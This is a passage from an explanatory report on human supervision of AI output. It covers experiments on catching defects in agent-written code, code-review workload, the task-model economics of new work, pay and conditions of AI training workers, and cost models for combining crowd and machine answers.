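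Knowledge of the field helped, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. Beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but even the advanced group missed more than two in five defects. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so for this kind of checking, programming skill seems to matter more than familiarity with the tool.

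It's hard to say whether people would do better or worse at work. They might take more care over code they will have to maintain, but they might also pay less attention to an agent that makes fewer mistakes. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts in this experiment were defective, which ought to have kept people alert. In an earlier interview with Dissanayake and colleagues, one regular AI user described examining the system's work at first but becoming "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job.

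### Code review, a profession turning supervisory

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before AI could write any. On a shared project, someone who wants to change the code submits a pull request, and a reviewer reads it, asks questions and decides whether to accept it. The practice depends on the author making the change easy to review and the reviewer giving it proper attention in return. Coding agents have greatly reduced the work of writing a change without doing the same for reviewing it.

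Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. Since AI-written changes became common on their projects, 78 percent had seen an increase in the number of changes to review, and 58 percent called the increase moderate or significant. Many described having to try to find out what a change's author had left out, including whether anyone had tested the code, what it was for, and who would maintain it. Rahman and colleagues call this work left to the reviewer "reviewability debt".

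The survey relied on self-reports rather than measured hours, but behavioural data that Rahman and colleagues cite are consistent with its findings. In an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. Another study they cite found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review at all, which leaves any bugs to be dealt with by whoever runs into them later.

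Reviewers also said how likely they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for four of the eight kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Rewriting code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
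| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The largest fall is for rewrites that are not supposed to change the program's behaviour. Tests can check only some of that behaviour, so the reviewer has to trust the author for the rest. For security-sensitive code, reviewers wanted an explanation from every author. The questions about AI always came second and asked specifically about a human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

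The reviewers in the survey describe themselves as much more careful than the participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, who mostly accepted defective code once it passed the checks. Part of the difference may be real, because many of the reviewers had years of experience and were judging other people's submissions to projects they maintained. But the participants in the experiment believed they had met every requirement, so what people say they would check is weak evidence of what they catch.

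Reviewers have started to be more selective about which AI-written changes they spend time on. Two-thirds wanted the tests to pass before they would begin a review, 57 percent wanted a clear description, and 42 percent wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code. Only 19 percent applied the same criteria regardless of the author. A few had begun to run an AI reviewer first to catch common problems, leaving design and risks to people.

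Programmers learn partly through code review, so rationing it also gives them fewer chances to learn. Several respondents said they had stopped writing long, educational comments on submissions that looked like unedited AI output. One said that reviews of human work require empathy and explanation "so the author learns", whereas reviews of AI work are "purely transactional". A beginner who submits AI-written code therefore misses both the practice of writing it and the lessons reviewers used to give. If companies keep hiring these beginners, future reviewers will have to come from among them.

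### Is poor checking the fault of the job?

A reasonable reply to all these results is that people check badly because their job is badly designed, with long blocks of text to read, too little time and no way of finding out what they missed. Bainbridge would have agreed with much of this. She recommended better displays, regular practice on simulators and, where possible, a short period of hands-on control in every shift. If the reply is right, better interfaces, lighter workloads and more training should help people catch more errors.

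Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the first of these. In their second study, twelve people tried three ways of summarising the agent's record. People caught the fewest wrong answers, 39 percent, when they used a flowchart of the agent's steps. Several of those who were fooled said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. People caught the most, 65 percent, when they used a checklist of the requirements for the answer, together with the assumptions the agent had made. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs, but it was a good reason to develop the checklist further.

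For the third study, they built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. The paper reports averages, from which readers can calculate the number of judgements of each kind.

| | Old interface | New interface |
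|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from a lower false alarm rate, which is the share of good cases that a checker blocks. The miss rate was 46 percent with both interfaces. People using the new one caught errors about 15 percent faster, although with so few participants that could be chance. They were also more confident when they were wrong. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, because the interface showed a tick whenever the agent had recorded a success, even if the record was wrong.

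Twelve people are too few to settle the matter. They also had a browser and could redo the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the two interfaces. Still, specialists carefully redesigned the interface after two rounds of research, and people found checking more pleasant but didn't catch more errors.

Another approach is to make checking harder to skip. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that forced people to think before relying on an AI's advice, for example by making them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction will tend to reject them.

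Some evidence suggests that workload affects how well people catch errors. In the programming experiment, people averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing defects after finding them, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have led people to get the other tasks right. The annotation experiment is stronger evidence because Beck and colleagues assigned extra work at random, and the people who had it let more errors through. An employer could act on that finding by having the checker flag mistakes and someone else fix them.

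Training and feedback look more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice alone might explain the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed, which suggests that they had learned to look harder for defects but not to doubt the result.

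A visible failure may have made people more careful only until the next success. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the researchers found no overall difference between defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after one.

Planting mistakes could keep people alert. Armstrong and Shah point to airport security, where random additional screening helps focus workers' attention, and data companies already check labellers by mixing in items with known answers. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors could avoid that problem if the software told people about each one afterwards, which would also give them feedback that ordinary work rarely provides.

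Job design, then, explains part of the poor checking. The most reliable improvement in any of these experiments came from a failed automatic check with a comment describing the error, which follows Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems "should fail obviously". This improvement also leaves the supervisor with the least to detect. Somebody has to foresee an error before they can write a check for it, so each new check leaves the supervisor with rarer and stranger mistakes and less practice at finding them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. The short period of hands-on control she suggested might, for a programmer, mean writing some code each week without an agent. The 2026 experiments each tested people in a single session, so they can't show whether that would be enough.

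## Is supervising AI new work, and how much of it is there?

A programmer who uses a coding agent no longer has to write all the code but has to check what the agent writes. Across an economy, the balance between work gained and work lost affects how much people earn. Economists have a model for working out that balance, and a separate method for deciding which jobs are new.

### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks that either people or machines do. Making a shirt, for example, takes spinning, weaving and dyeing, but also design, accounting and sales. Imagine the tasks along a line, with those that suit people best at the far end. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest, up to the end of the line at N. In the simplest version of the model, the line is always one unit long, and

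labour's share of income = N − I.

Suppose the line runs from 0 to 1 and machines do the first 40 percent, so labour's share is 60 percent. If automation moves I to 0.5, labour's share falls to 50 percent. If new tasks that only people can do then move N to 1.1, the oldest tasks, at the machine end, drop out to keep the line one unit long, and labour's share returns to 60 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss the displacement effect and the gain the reinstatement effect.

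This version assumes that each task always takes the same share of spending. Without that assumption, labour's share also depends on the relative cost of people and machines, but automation still lowers labour's share and new tasks still raise it.

A smaller labour share doesn't always mean lower total wages, because automation also raises output. A company that adds $100 million of value and has a labour share of 60 percent pays $60 million in wages. If automation cuts the share to 50 percent, the company must add $120 million of value to pay the same amount. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry most about "so-so technologies", such as poor automated customer service, which replace people without raising output much.

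New tasks can appear in a different line of work from the tasks that machines took over. As American farms mechanised between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent. Labour's share of industrial income rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890, partly because factories needed people for new jobs. Katya similarly moved into a new line of work, writing rubrics for Mercor after AI had automated much of her work in content marketing.

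For the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. They infer these figures from changes in each industry's labour share that the costs of labour and capital don't explain, treating falls as displacement by automation and rises as reinstatement through new tasks. If an industry automated some tasks and added new ones at the same time, the method would pick up only the difference. It also assumes competitive markets, so a company that raised its profits because it had few rivals could look as if it had automated.

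Supervision can be a new task and still leave fewer people in work. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Output per worker rises, but the shop needs three fewer people. To judge whether supervising AI makes up for the work AI takes over, we would need to know how many hours supervision takes as well as whether it is new.

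### How economists identify new work

In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) identify new jobs by their titles. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles to classify the occupations people write on surveys, and adds titles as they become common in the answers. Autor and colleagues count a title as new when it first appears in the index. "Artificial intelligence specialist" was added in 2000, and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. The researchers then match each worker's own description to the closest title within the same occupational category.

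One study found that 18.3 percent of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. Previous researchers couldn't see individual workers' answers and had to assume that if 5 percent of an occupation's titles were new, 5 percent of its jobs were too. That method puts the share at about one in three. Even the lower figure covers nearly five decades of new titles, and only a third of the people in new work held titles linked to technology. The rest had jobs such as conference planner.

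New work tends to go to younger and more educated people. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than high school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. Workers under 30 were more likely to do it than any other age group.

It also pays about 1.8 percent more than older work, after allowing for the same factors. This premium is larger for newer titles, especially those linked to technology. The table gives the premium in log points, which are close to percentages at this size.

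| When the title entered the index | Linked to technology | Other new titles |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | about 0 | −1.3 |

Autor and colleagues think the premium pays for expertise that is scarce when a job is new, and that it fades as more people learn the work. The newest jobs might instead pay better for some other reason, and continue to do so as they age. The data can't rule this out, but the same decline appears in both columns, which makes fading the more likely explanation.

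Research on job advertisements fits the idea that expertise spreads. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) summarises a study by Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, who traced 6,259 technologies through patents and 300 million job postings. The share of jobs associated with a technology that require a college degree falls from 57 percent when the technology first appears to 34 percent eighty years later.

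### Does supervising AI fit the pattern?

A Bloomberg column in Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), calls professional AI trainers a clear example of new work caused by AI. The Census index can't confirm this, because the Census Bureau last updated it in 2018, years before labs began hiring professionals on this scale. A newer job title written on the survey form gets matched to the closest older one. But Autor and colleagues also found several traits that new jobs share, and these can serve as tests of whether a job is new.

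New work tends to appear when demand for something rises suddenly. In 1950, the share of people in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in US counties where the government had paid for large factories during the Second World War than in similar counties without them. Expert training work fits this pattern well, because it grew when AI companies started spending billions of dollars on professional judgement. Operational supervision fits it too, because companies need more checking as they adopt AI. The surge in code review is one example.

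The education test is less clear. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 people who do data work through platforms in Europe. Many were highly educated but often had trouble getting other work, for example because they were migrants or cared for relatives. An engineer who tags images because no local employer recognises her degree isn't using her engineering expertise or any new expertise. It makes more sense to ask what education the job requires, such as the law degree usually needed to write legal rubrics but not to tag a video.

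Workers' ages are slight evidence against classing expert training work as new work. The professionals who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks had almost 13 years' experience on average, so most of them were probably over 30. People already in the job do most operational supervision, so their age and education reflect the occupation they chose years ago.

Pay is the hardest test to apply. A lawyer who earns $400 an hour for writing rubrics is paid mainly for knowing the law, and legal knowledge was scarce long before AI. To find out what the newer skill of turning that knowledge into a rubric is worth, we would have to compare lawyers who have it with equally good lawyers who don't, and advertised rates don't allow this. These rates are also hourly, whereas Autor and colleagues measured annual earnings, which can be low even for someone with a high hourly rate if their projects keep stopping. Operational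 supervision usually has no separate wage, because a doctor who edits AI drafts gets one salary for the whole job.

New work can also benefit people after they leave it. Autor and colleagues linked individual workers' census records and found that those in new work in 1940 earned about 1 percent more in 1950 than similar people, after allowing for whether they were still in new work. It is too early to run this test on AI trainers.

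We also don't know whether their premium will fade, because Autor and colleagues compared titles introduced decades apart. Simple labelling probably never had a premium, because almost anyone could do it. UCLA Anderson Review cites an older estimate that the median worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned $1.77 an hour.

### New occupations, new tasks and old piecework

Only some AI training work looks new. Writing rubrics and building practice worlds are beginning to become an occupation, with specialist employers, entrance tests and skills that people have to learn. But many people who do this work have another profession and might never call themselves AI trainers. Tagging clips is much the same piecework that Mechanical Turk offered in 2005, even if the worker is now called an "AI trainer".

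Most operational supervision is a set of tasks within existing occupations. A programmer who reviews an agent's code is still a programmer, so counting new job titles misses the change. The task model can account for this change, and Acemoglu and Restrepo include more specialised functions in existing jobs, such as those of loan analysts, among their examples of new tasks. They cite evidence that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where titles or tasks changed.

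But some of this checking isn't new. Senior lawyers have always checked drafts by junior lawyers. If AI now writes the draft and the senior lawyer still checks it, the firm has automated one task and kept another. In the model, I has moved and N hasn't, so labour's share falls. Better candidates for new tasks include working out what an agent assumed when it filled gaps in its instructions, and deciding which cases a system may handle without review. Many supervisors do both old and new checking, and their job titles don't show how much of each.

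Some operational supervisors have new job titles. The Economist's *Despite job loss fears, AI is creating high-value roles* describes remote troubleshooters for robotaxis, who need to understand the technology and calm passengers locked inside a broken-down car. It also cites a study of 50 information technology jobs in rich countries, in which AI risk-and-governance specialist was the fastest-growing job. These specialists typically try to stop AI agents from leaking data or crashing a company's systems, which is mostly supervision from over the loop.

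### How many people do it

The best figures are for training work, and even those mostly come from individual companies. Advisor Perspectives reports that around 30,000 people train models for Mercor. Outsource Accelerator's *AI human trainers weigh high pay against job risk*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says Mercor enlisted more than 30,000 contractors in 2025. The number working in any given week was probably lower, because people who join over a year don't all work at the same time, and a project can end after two days.

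Mercor's spending gives a better idea of how much work there is. The company pays contractors more than $2 million a day, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Moneywise's *'Workers are treated like cattle'*, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told The Economist that its experts earn an average of $90 an hour. Together, these figures imply about 22,000 hours of work a day, which equals about 2,800 full-time jobs if Mercor pays this amount five days a week, or 3,900 if it pays it every day. For 30,000 people, that averages between four and five hours a week each. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different reports and may not cover exactly the same people, but it suggests that a headcount can exaggerate the amount of work about tenfold.

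Adding up headcounts from several platforms would make this worse. Ruth Fowler, the screenwriter hired by four platforms, could appear in four companies' figures.

Job advertisements can undercount or overcount the work available. On 5 December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 open roles from 60 platforms (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). One listing can recruit hundreds of people, so the number of places could be much higher. It could also be lower if platforms leave listings up to collect applicants for projects that haven't started.

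LinkedIn's figures are broader but harder to interpret. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports 1.3 million new AI roles "like AI Engineers, Forward-Deployed Engineers and Data Annotators" (forward-deployed engineers install and adapt AI tools at a customer's workplace). The total doesn't show how many of these roles involve supervising AI. Data annotator also ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). LinkedIn ranked the jobs by how fast the number of members starting each one grew between January 2023 and July 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *25 fastest-growing jobs in the US*, so a job can rank high even if few people do it.

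Official surveys could avoid counting people twice, but they would miss much of this work even with an up-to-date index. The American Community Survey, which Autor and colleagues used, asks people with several jobs to describe the one where they worked the most hours, so a lawyer who writes rubrics in the evenings is recorded as a lawyer.

Operational supervision is even harder to count, because many people do it for only part of their day. It could easily be the larger of the two. The United States has roughly 160 million workers. If only one in a hundred spent an hour a week checking AI output, that would be 1.6 million hours a week, equal to 40,000 full-time jobs and at least ten times the estimate for Mercor. Many of those hours would replace time that people used to spend doing the task themselves, so the total amount of work wouldn't necessarily increase.

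### What training work pays

Reported pay for training work ranges from less than $2 an hour to the $1,000 in the title of the Advisor Perspectives column. Much of that range comes from comparing different kinds of work, and from comparing what workers earned (the lowest rates) with what recruiters offered (most of the highest).

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union survey of US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. The table compares this with the other rates.

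| Who | Hourly rate | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | $1.77 | Older estimate of median earnings, cited in UCLA Anderson Review |
| US data workers | $15 | Median that workers reported to AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| All AI training roles, December 2026 | $50 | Median advertised rate on AITraining.jobs |
| Mercor's experts | $90 | Average given by Mercor's chief executive to The Economist |
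| Software engineers | up to $120 | Advertised rate in PYMNTS |
| Physicists | $170 | Advertised rate in PYMNTS |
| Lawyers | up to $400 | Advertised rate in PYMNTS |

The $50 median counts each advertised rate once, however many people the platform hires at it. If platforms recruit hundreds of taggers through one listing and a single physicist through another, the typical worker earns less than that median.

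Pay also varies widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares median advertised rates for roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI offered $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Some of the gap must reflect differences in the experts that platforms want, because the categories are broad. A category that covers both medicine and nursing could include surgeons on one platform and nurses on another. Still, gaps this wide suggest that the market does not yet have a standard price for this work.

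### The survey of US data workers

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), published the survey in September 2025 with the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. Many such workers are employed by contractors that serve large technology companies. One of them, Kirn Gill II, rates the quality of Google's search results.

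The median worker had 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Eighty-six percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and only 23 percent had health insurance through their employer.

Two-thirds also spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone with the median wage and hours earns $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting would cut their real hourly rate from $15 to $13.59, and eight would cut it to $11.76.

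Some of the complaints concern the quality of the work as well as its conditions. Employers often give workers an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers given an estimate felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training. If these workers are right, some of the errors in training data come from the way employers organise the work.

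A sample of 160 can't represent every US data worker, and people with complaints may be more willing to answer a union's questions. The union also has an interest in showing that conditions are poor. The figures are better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

The arguments for the work are its high hourly pay and flexible hours. Foody's average of $90 is six times the survey's median, but both figures could be right, because Mercor recruits professionals and many of the survey's respondents do more routine rating. Workers in the union's study also valued flexible and accessible work. Flexibility is worth more to a lawyer who wants a few extra hours than to someone who depends on the job for rent.

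The gap in annual pay is much smaller. If Mercor's payments of $2 million a day were shared equally among 30,000 people, each would receive between $17,000 and $24,000 a year, close to the $22,620 in the survey. The Mercor contractors would earn this in far fewer hours, but they would still need another source of income.

### Employees or contractors?

Mercor's trainers are contractors, and Moneywise reports that some critics call such work a "scheme to misclassify workers". Misclassification means treating someone who is legally an employee as an independent contractor. In the United States, employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage, many are entitled to overtime, and their employers pay part of their payroll taxes. Independent contractors have none of these protections, and companies don't have to pay them for time spent waiting.

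The legal tests for whether a worker is an employee vary by state. California, where Mercor is based, has one of the strictest. Except in some professions, it presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that it doesn't control how the worker does the job, that the work falls outside the company's usual business, and that the worker has an independent business doing the same kind of work.

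In expert training work, monitoring software and target times suggest control, while the freedom to work for several platforms at once suggests independence. Training AI models looks like the usual business of a company that sells training data, but a platform could reply that its business is introducing experts to AI labs, much as ride-hailing companies have argued that they only connect drivers with passengers. A lawyer with her own practice could more easily show that she has an independent trade than a former copywriter whose only income comes from the platform.

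Reclassifying data workers as employees could entitle contractors to pay for time spent waiting, but it would do little for someone a subcontractor already employs at $15 an hour.

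## When is it cheaper to leave part of a system to people than to automate it?

In human computation, a program sends some steps of its work to people. Each answer they give costs money, takes time to arrive and may be wrong. For example, someone who earns $15 an hour and labels 150 pictures an hour costs 10 cents a picture and takes 24 seconds over each. If that person is right 80 percent of the time, an engineer can compare these figures with a machine's price, speed and accuracy. But the engineer can also buy several answers to the same question, so the comparison has to start with what a group of workers can do.

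### Getting reliable answers from unreliable workers

The simplest way to combine answers is to take a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each worker is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. A majority of three is right if all three workers are right (0.8³, or 51.2 percent) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4 percent), for a total of 89.6 percent. With five workers, it is right 94.2 percent of the time.

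The table extends this illustration to nine workers at 10 cents an answer. In its last column, every worker gets the same 10 percent of the pictures wrong. Workers are right 88.9 percent of the time on the rest, so each worker's overall accuracy is still 80 percent.

| Workers asked | Cost per picture | Accuracy if mistakes are independent | Cost of each point gained since the row above | Accuracy if one picture in ten fools everybody |
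|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | 80.0% | – | 80.0% |
| 3 | $0.30 | 89.6% | 2.1 cents | 86.9% |
| 5 | $0.50 | 94.2% | 4.3 cents | 89.0% |
| 7 | $0.70 | 96.7% | 8.1 cents | 89.6% |
| 9 | $0.90 | 98.0% | 14.5 cents | 89.9% |

Each extra pair of workers costs 20 cents and improves accuracy less than the pair before. If some pictures fool every worker, accuracy never passes 90 percent, however many workers the buyer pays. The buyer can't find these pictures by looking for disagreement, because the workers all give the same wrong answer.

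In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sorted photographs of galaxies by shape. Distant spiral galaxies look smooth in a blurred picture, so volunteers tended to call them elliptical, and collecting more votes couldn't correct this error. According to *Galaxy Zoo*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, the astronomers removed bad data, corrected for bias and gave the best volunteers more weight. The results, from 40 million classifications, agreed strongly with three smaller sets that professional astronomers had made.

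In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic method for weighting workers, which works even when nobody knows the right answers. The program first takes the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct and scores every worker against those answers. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to workers with higher scores, rescores the workers, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. The method also keeps a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, since a worker might often read sevens as ones but rarely ones as sevens.

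Weighting can overturn a majority. Suppose one worker who is right 90 percent of the time answers A, and two who are right 60 percent of the time answer B. If A and B were equally likely at the start and the workers' mistakes are independent, the odds on A are

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.6 ÷ 0.4)² = 9 ÷ 2.25 = 4 to 1.

A is therefore 80 percent likely to be right, although most workers chose B. Someone who clicks at random has odds of 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1, so their answer doesn't affect the result. This is useful because, as Quinn and Bederson point out, payment gives anonymous workers a reason to cheat.

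The method judges workers by how well they agree with one another, so when most of them make the same mistake, it rates the few who answer correctly as unreliable. Data companies mix in questions with known answers, which are a better standard for scoring workers than agreement.

Voting also requires that different people can give the same answer. If ten people correct the same paragraph, they will probably write ten different paragraphs. Soylent, a word processor that sends text to online workers, therefore splits the job into three stages, a pattern called Find-Fix-Verify. *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* (Allen, He and Gadiraju, 2023) explains the pattern with the example of revising a news story. One group marks the errors, a second group corrects them, and a third group checks the corrections. Workers in the last stage choose instead of writing,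 so their answers can be combined by voting. Splitting the job also stops a lazy worker from correcting one easy typo and leaving the rest.

A related pattern, iterate-and-vote, suits tasks such as describing pictures for blind people. Workers write descriptions, and others vote for the best one.

Having several people check each other's work can cost more than hiring one editor. Suppose three people look for errors in a paragraph and find two. For each error, three people suggest a correction and five vote on the suggestions. That makes 19 small tasks, which cost $1.90 at 10 cents each. An editor paid $30 an hour would cost less if they could do the job in under 3.8 minutes.

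### Buying another answer only when it is worth the price

Collecting a fixed number of votes wastes money on easy questions. If the first two of three workers agree, the third can't change the majority. Asking the third only when the first two disagree gives the same 89.6 percent accuracy as always asking all three, with an average of 2.32 answers. Stopping a vote of five as soon as three people agree cuts the average from five answers to 3.63.

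The buyer can also compare the price of another answer with what it is likely to add, which decision theorists call its value of information. Suppose a correct result is worth $1, each worker is right 80 percent of the time, and one has answered. If a second worker agrees, the buyer becomes more confident but keeps the same answer. If the second worker disagrees, the two answers are equally likely and the buyer can only guess. The second vote alone does not make the final answer more likely to be right in either case, so it seems to be worth nothing.

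But the second vote makes a useful third vote possible. Continuing to a majority of three raises accuracy by 9.6 points, which is worth 9.6 cents, and takes an average of 1.32 more votes. Continuing is therefore worthwhile if each vote costs less than about 7 cents, but a program that evaluated only the next vote would stop too early.

Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012), in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, built a system called CrowdSynth to decide whether to collect more volunteer votes on each picture in Galaxy Zoo. It starts with 453 measurements that image software has taken from the picture. One model uses these and the votes so far to estimate the right answer, and another predicts the next vote. The system then simulates many ways the voting could continue and compares stopping now with stopping later. If more votes look worthwhile, it collects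 one more and repeats the calculation.

Looking far ahead mattered because a single vote was weak evidence. For some galaxies, even ten identical votes in a row would not have changed the system's answer. Programs that looked up to 16 votes ahead mostly did worse than those that simulated the voting to its end.

Kamar and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 galaxies that had received 44,350 votes in the original project. It reached 95 percent accuracy with 23 percent of the votes, about ten per galaxy. With 47 percent, about 21 per galaxy, it was as accurate as a system that used all the votes. When they set the price of a vote high enough, no method did better than collecting no votes and relying on the image software.

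Kamar and colleagues calculated these savings by replaying recorded votes. To measure accuracy, they counted an answer as correct if at least 80 percent of a galaxy's volunteers eventually chose it, or "undecidable" as correct if no answer reached 80 percent. CrowdSynth was therefore predicting the crowd's final verdict early. This is a reasonable target because experts agree with more than 90 percent of the verdicts that reach the threshold, but the system would repeat any mistake that the whole crowd made.

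The system also had a training set of 628,354 galaxies that volunteers had already classified. A new project would have to collect many votes before its system could learn which ones to skip. Using fewer votes is worthwhile even when they are unpaid, because volunteers typically make only a few contributions before they leave, according to *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science* (Segal, Kamar and colleagues).

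The price of human help can also change from minute to minute. *Complementary computing* (Horvitz and Paek, 2007) studied VoiceDialer, a telephone system at Microsoft that tried to recognise which of more than 20,000 names a caller had spoken. In about 60,000 logged sessions, the system put 45 percent of callers through without help. Another 25 percent asked for an operator, and 13 percent hung up. Most of the rest went to an operator after the system's attempts failed.

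Horvitz and Paek trained models to predict, at each step of a call, how it would end and how long that would take. The inputs included the speech recogniser's confidence scores for its best guesses. Their rule was to transfer a caller to an operator when the expected time left with the machine, including any later wait for an operator, was longer than the current wait for an operator.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the machine will succeed in 20 more seconds, and a 40 percent chance that it will fail after 40 seconds and send the caller to an operator. If the wait for an operator is W seconds, staying with the machine takes an average of

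0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (40 + W) = 28 + 0.4W seconds.

With a 30-second queue for a person, staying with the machine takes 40 seconds on average, so the system should transfer the caller immediately. With a 60-second queue, staying takes 52 seconds on average, so the caller should continue with the machine. The machine performs equally well in both cases, and only the wait for a person differs.

In simulations on the logged calls, the rule shortened the average call at each step when the wait for an operator was 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Horvitz and Paek show the savings in charts but give no overall figure. They assumed that operators always solve the problem at once and that one more transfer doesn't lengthen the queue. The second assumption would fail if many callers were transferred at the same time. *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek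 and Horvitz, 2004) had already combined call routing with a model of the queue.

Saving callers' time doesn't necessarily save money, so Horvitz and Paek also set out a fuller calculation that includes the operator's cost, the caller's frustration with repeated errors, and the business lost when callers hang up. They didn't estimate any of these. A company that counts only operators' wages will keep too many callers talking to the machine.

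### The break-even volume

CrowdSynth and VoiceDialer combined people with software that already existed. A company that has yet to build the software must also ask whether it has enough work to justify the expense:

break-even volume = fixed cost of automation ÷ (cost of a human answer − cost of a machine answer).

Suppose an automated system costs $500,000 to build, a human answer costs $0.50 and a machine answer costs $0.01. Automation saves $0.49 per item, so the company breaks even after about 1.02 million items. If the $0.50 pays for the five 10-cent votes in the earlier table, the machine would have to be right about 94 percent of the time for a fair comparison.

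The next table, also illustrative, changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Saving per item | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $0.49 | 1.02 million |
| Machine answers become free | $0.50 | 1.00 million |
| The system costs $50,000 to build | $0.49 | 102,000 |
| People still have to answer one item in five | $0.39 | 1.28 million |
| The machine makes two more mistakes per 100 items, at $10 each | $0.29 | 1.72 million |

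Making machine answers free hardly changes whether automation is cheaper than using people, because the answers were already cheap. A fall in the cost of building the system matters far more. Mistakes can matter more than the price of running the machine or the need for some human help, and a company could easily leave them out of the comparison because they don't appear on the computing bill.

In 1997, the Postal Service's keyers received more than a million images every half hour, so even an expensive improvement to the reading software could pay for itself quickly. But addresses like "the yellow house across from the gas station" are too rare and too varied to repay the cost of automating them, so it makes sense to leave them to a person even if a machine could learn to read them.

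### How much of a task to automate

The break-even formula compares only two options, a finished machine and no machine. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that also chooses how accurate to make the machine. A less accurate machine costs less but leaves more of the work to people.

Their model starts with a firm's wage bill for a task. Only a share δ of workers' time goes on the part that AI could do, and the AI saves a share r of that time. The total cost is then

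wages × [δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] + cost of the AI.

For example, suppose the wage bill is $1 million, and the AI could help with 60 percent of the work and cut the time spent on that part by 80 percent. Wages fall to $520,000, so the AI is worth having if it costs less than $480,000 over the same period.

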